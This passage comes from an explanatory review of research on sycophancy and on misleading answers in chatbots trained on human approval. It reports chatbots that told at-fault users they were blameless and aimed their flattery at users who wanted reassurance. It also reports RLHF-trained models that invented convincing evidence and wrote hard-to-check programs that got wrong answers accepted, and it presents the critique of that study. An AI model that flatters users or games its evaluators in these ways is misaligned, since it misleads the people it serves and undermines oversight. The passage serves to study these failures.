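Before training, the chatbot told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. That figure rose by three to four percentage points for every ten-point increase in the percentage of training users who wanted reassurance. When no training users wanted reassurance, the figure stayed about the same. The chatbot also sided more often with posters who weren't at fault, so it had become more lenient with everyone.

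To check whether it had also become worse at telling the two groups apart, the researchers used a standard measure from signal detection:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of blameless posters the chatbot clears, F is the share of at-fault posters it clears, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. The starting values of 61% and 34% give a d′ of about 0.69. If F rose to 50%, H would have to rise to about 75% to keep d′ the same. The trained chatbots roughly followed this pattern, and if anything d′ rose slightly. They could still distinguish the two groups but had a lower threshold for clearing a poster.

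Asking the chatbot for honesty barely helped. When at-fault posters asked to be told if they were wrong, the chatbot's tendency to clear them still rose by 11 points, compared with 13 without the request.

When training included each user's goal, the chatbot told at least 96% of posters who wanted reassurance that they were not at fault, whether or not that was true, and became stricter with the others. Williams and colleagues found similar targeting. Information about the user therefore affects who receives the flattery, and without it the chatbot also flattered people who had asked for the opposite.

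Chatbots increasingly have information about their users. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on messages from simulated users. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the message made the models about seven percentage points more likely to agree when they should have objected. The models received no further training, so the test shows that profiles can affect replies, but not that a model has learned to exploit them.

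### Answers that convinced evaluators

Simulated users can be gullible because they were designed to be. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval, commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), could produce answers that fooled real people.

Thirty-five people judged answers to questions about long passages, and 10 students judged computer programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

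These people judged the results but did not supply the reward. For the questions, one reward model was trained on earlier judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies. Programs earned reward if they passed the two easiest tests, a rule that roughly matched how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

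Training made people approve of more answers, while the share of correct answers barely increased. The table also shows how often evaluators accepted an answer that was wrong, on questions that both versions of the model got wrong:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, earlier judgements | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
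| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Carelessness among evaluators does not seem to explain the change. They used the full three minutes for answers from both versions, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. That model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own simple tests. In one example, a faulty program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

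### What the evaluators' results can support

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the training, which they described in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. Carroll had co-led the study of simulated users. The critics accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, but argue that this experiment made misleading answers almost unavoidable.

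The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, the pieces of words that a language model processes. The program cut them to fewer than 500, and in about 86% to 88% of cases the remaining text had too little information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the passage, so it could not have recognized the right answer even if the language model had found it. Sounding convincing was one of the few ways left to raise the score. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the language model picked the same letter about 98% of the time.

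The researchers then gave both models the full passages, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with 50% for guessing. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn correct answers, but the other changes also affected the result.

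The critics reran only the version based on Chatbot Arena and did not repeat the test with human evaluators. In the programming task, the program had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics did not retrain a model with this fault fixed.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say many companies also have to shorten long texts. They left the passage out of the reward model's input to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

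The critique does not change the fact that the original evaluators accepted more wrong answers, but it weakens the claim that ordinary training produces such answers. Telling the truth became a good way to earn reward once the model could find the answer and the reward model could check it. The study is still a useful warning about cases where neither is possible.

### How strongly people reward agreement

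Training on approval encourages flattery more when people rate flattering replies more highly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta examined three large collections of real people's choices between replies. An automated grader scored how much each reply agreed with the user. The researchers then subtracted the share of comparisons in which people preferred the less agreeable reply from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one.

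The difference was 10.6 percentage points in a set of crowdworkers' choices and 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena. It was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection designed to include people with diverse values from five countries. The preferred reply often agreed with a claim that was true, and in those cases agreeing was not a fault.

The averages obscure a large difference between the datasets. When users made unjustified claims about morality or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. The voters were users choosing for themselves, whereas the annotators were taking part in a study of values. People's roles may therefore affect what a chatbot learns from their approval, although the two groups also judged different conversations.

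Ratings from ordinary use give more reason for concern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It used language models to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a belief that the user was being persecuted. Severe cases of each kind made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that had this potential, so training on those ratings would tend to encourage such conversations.
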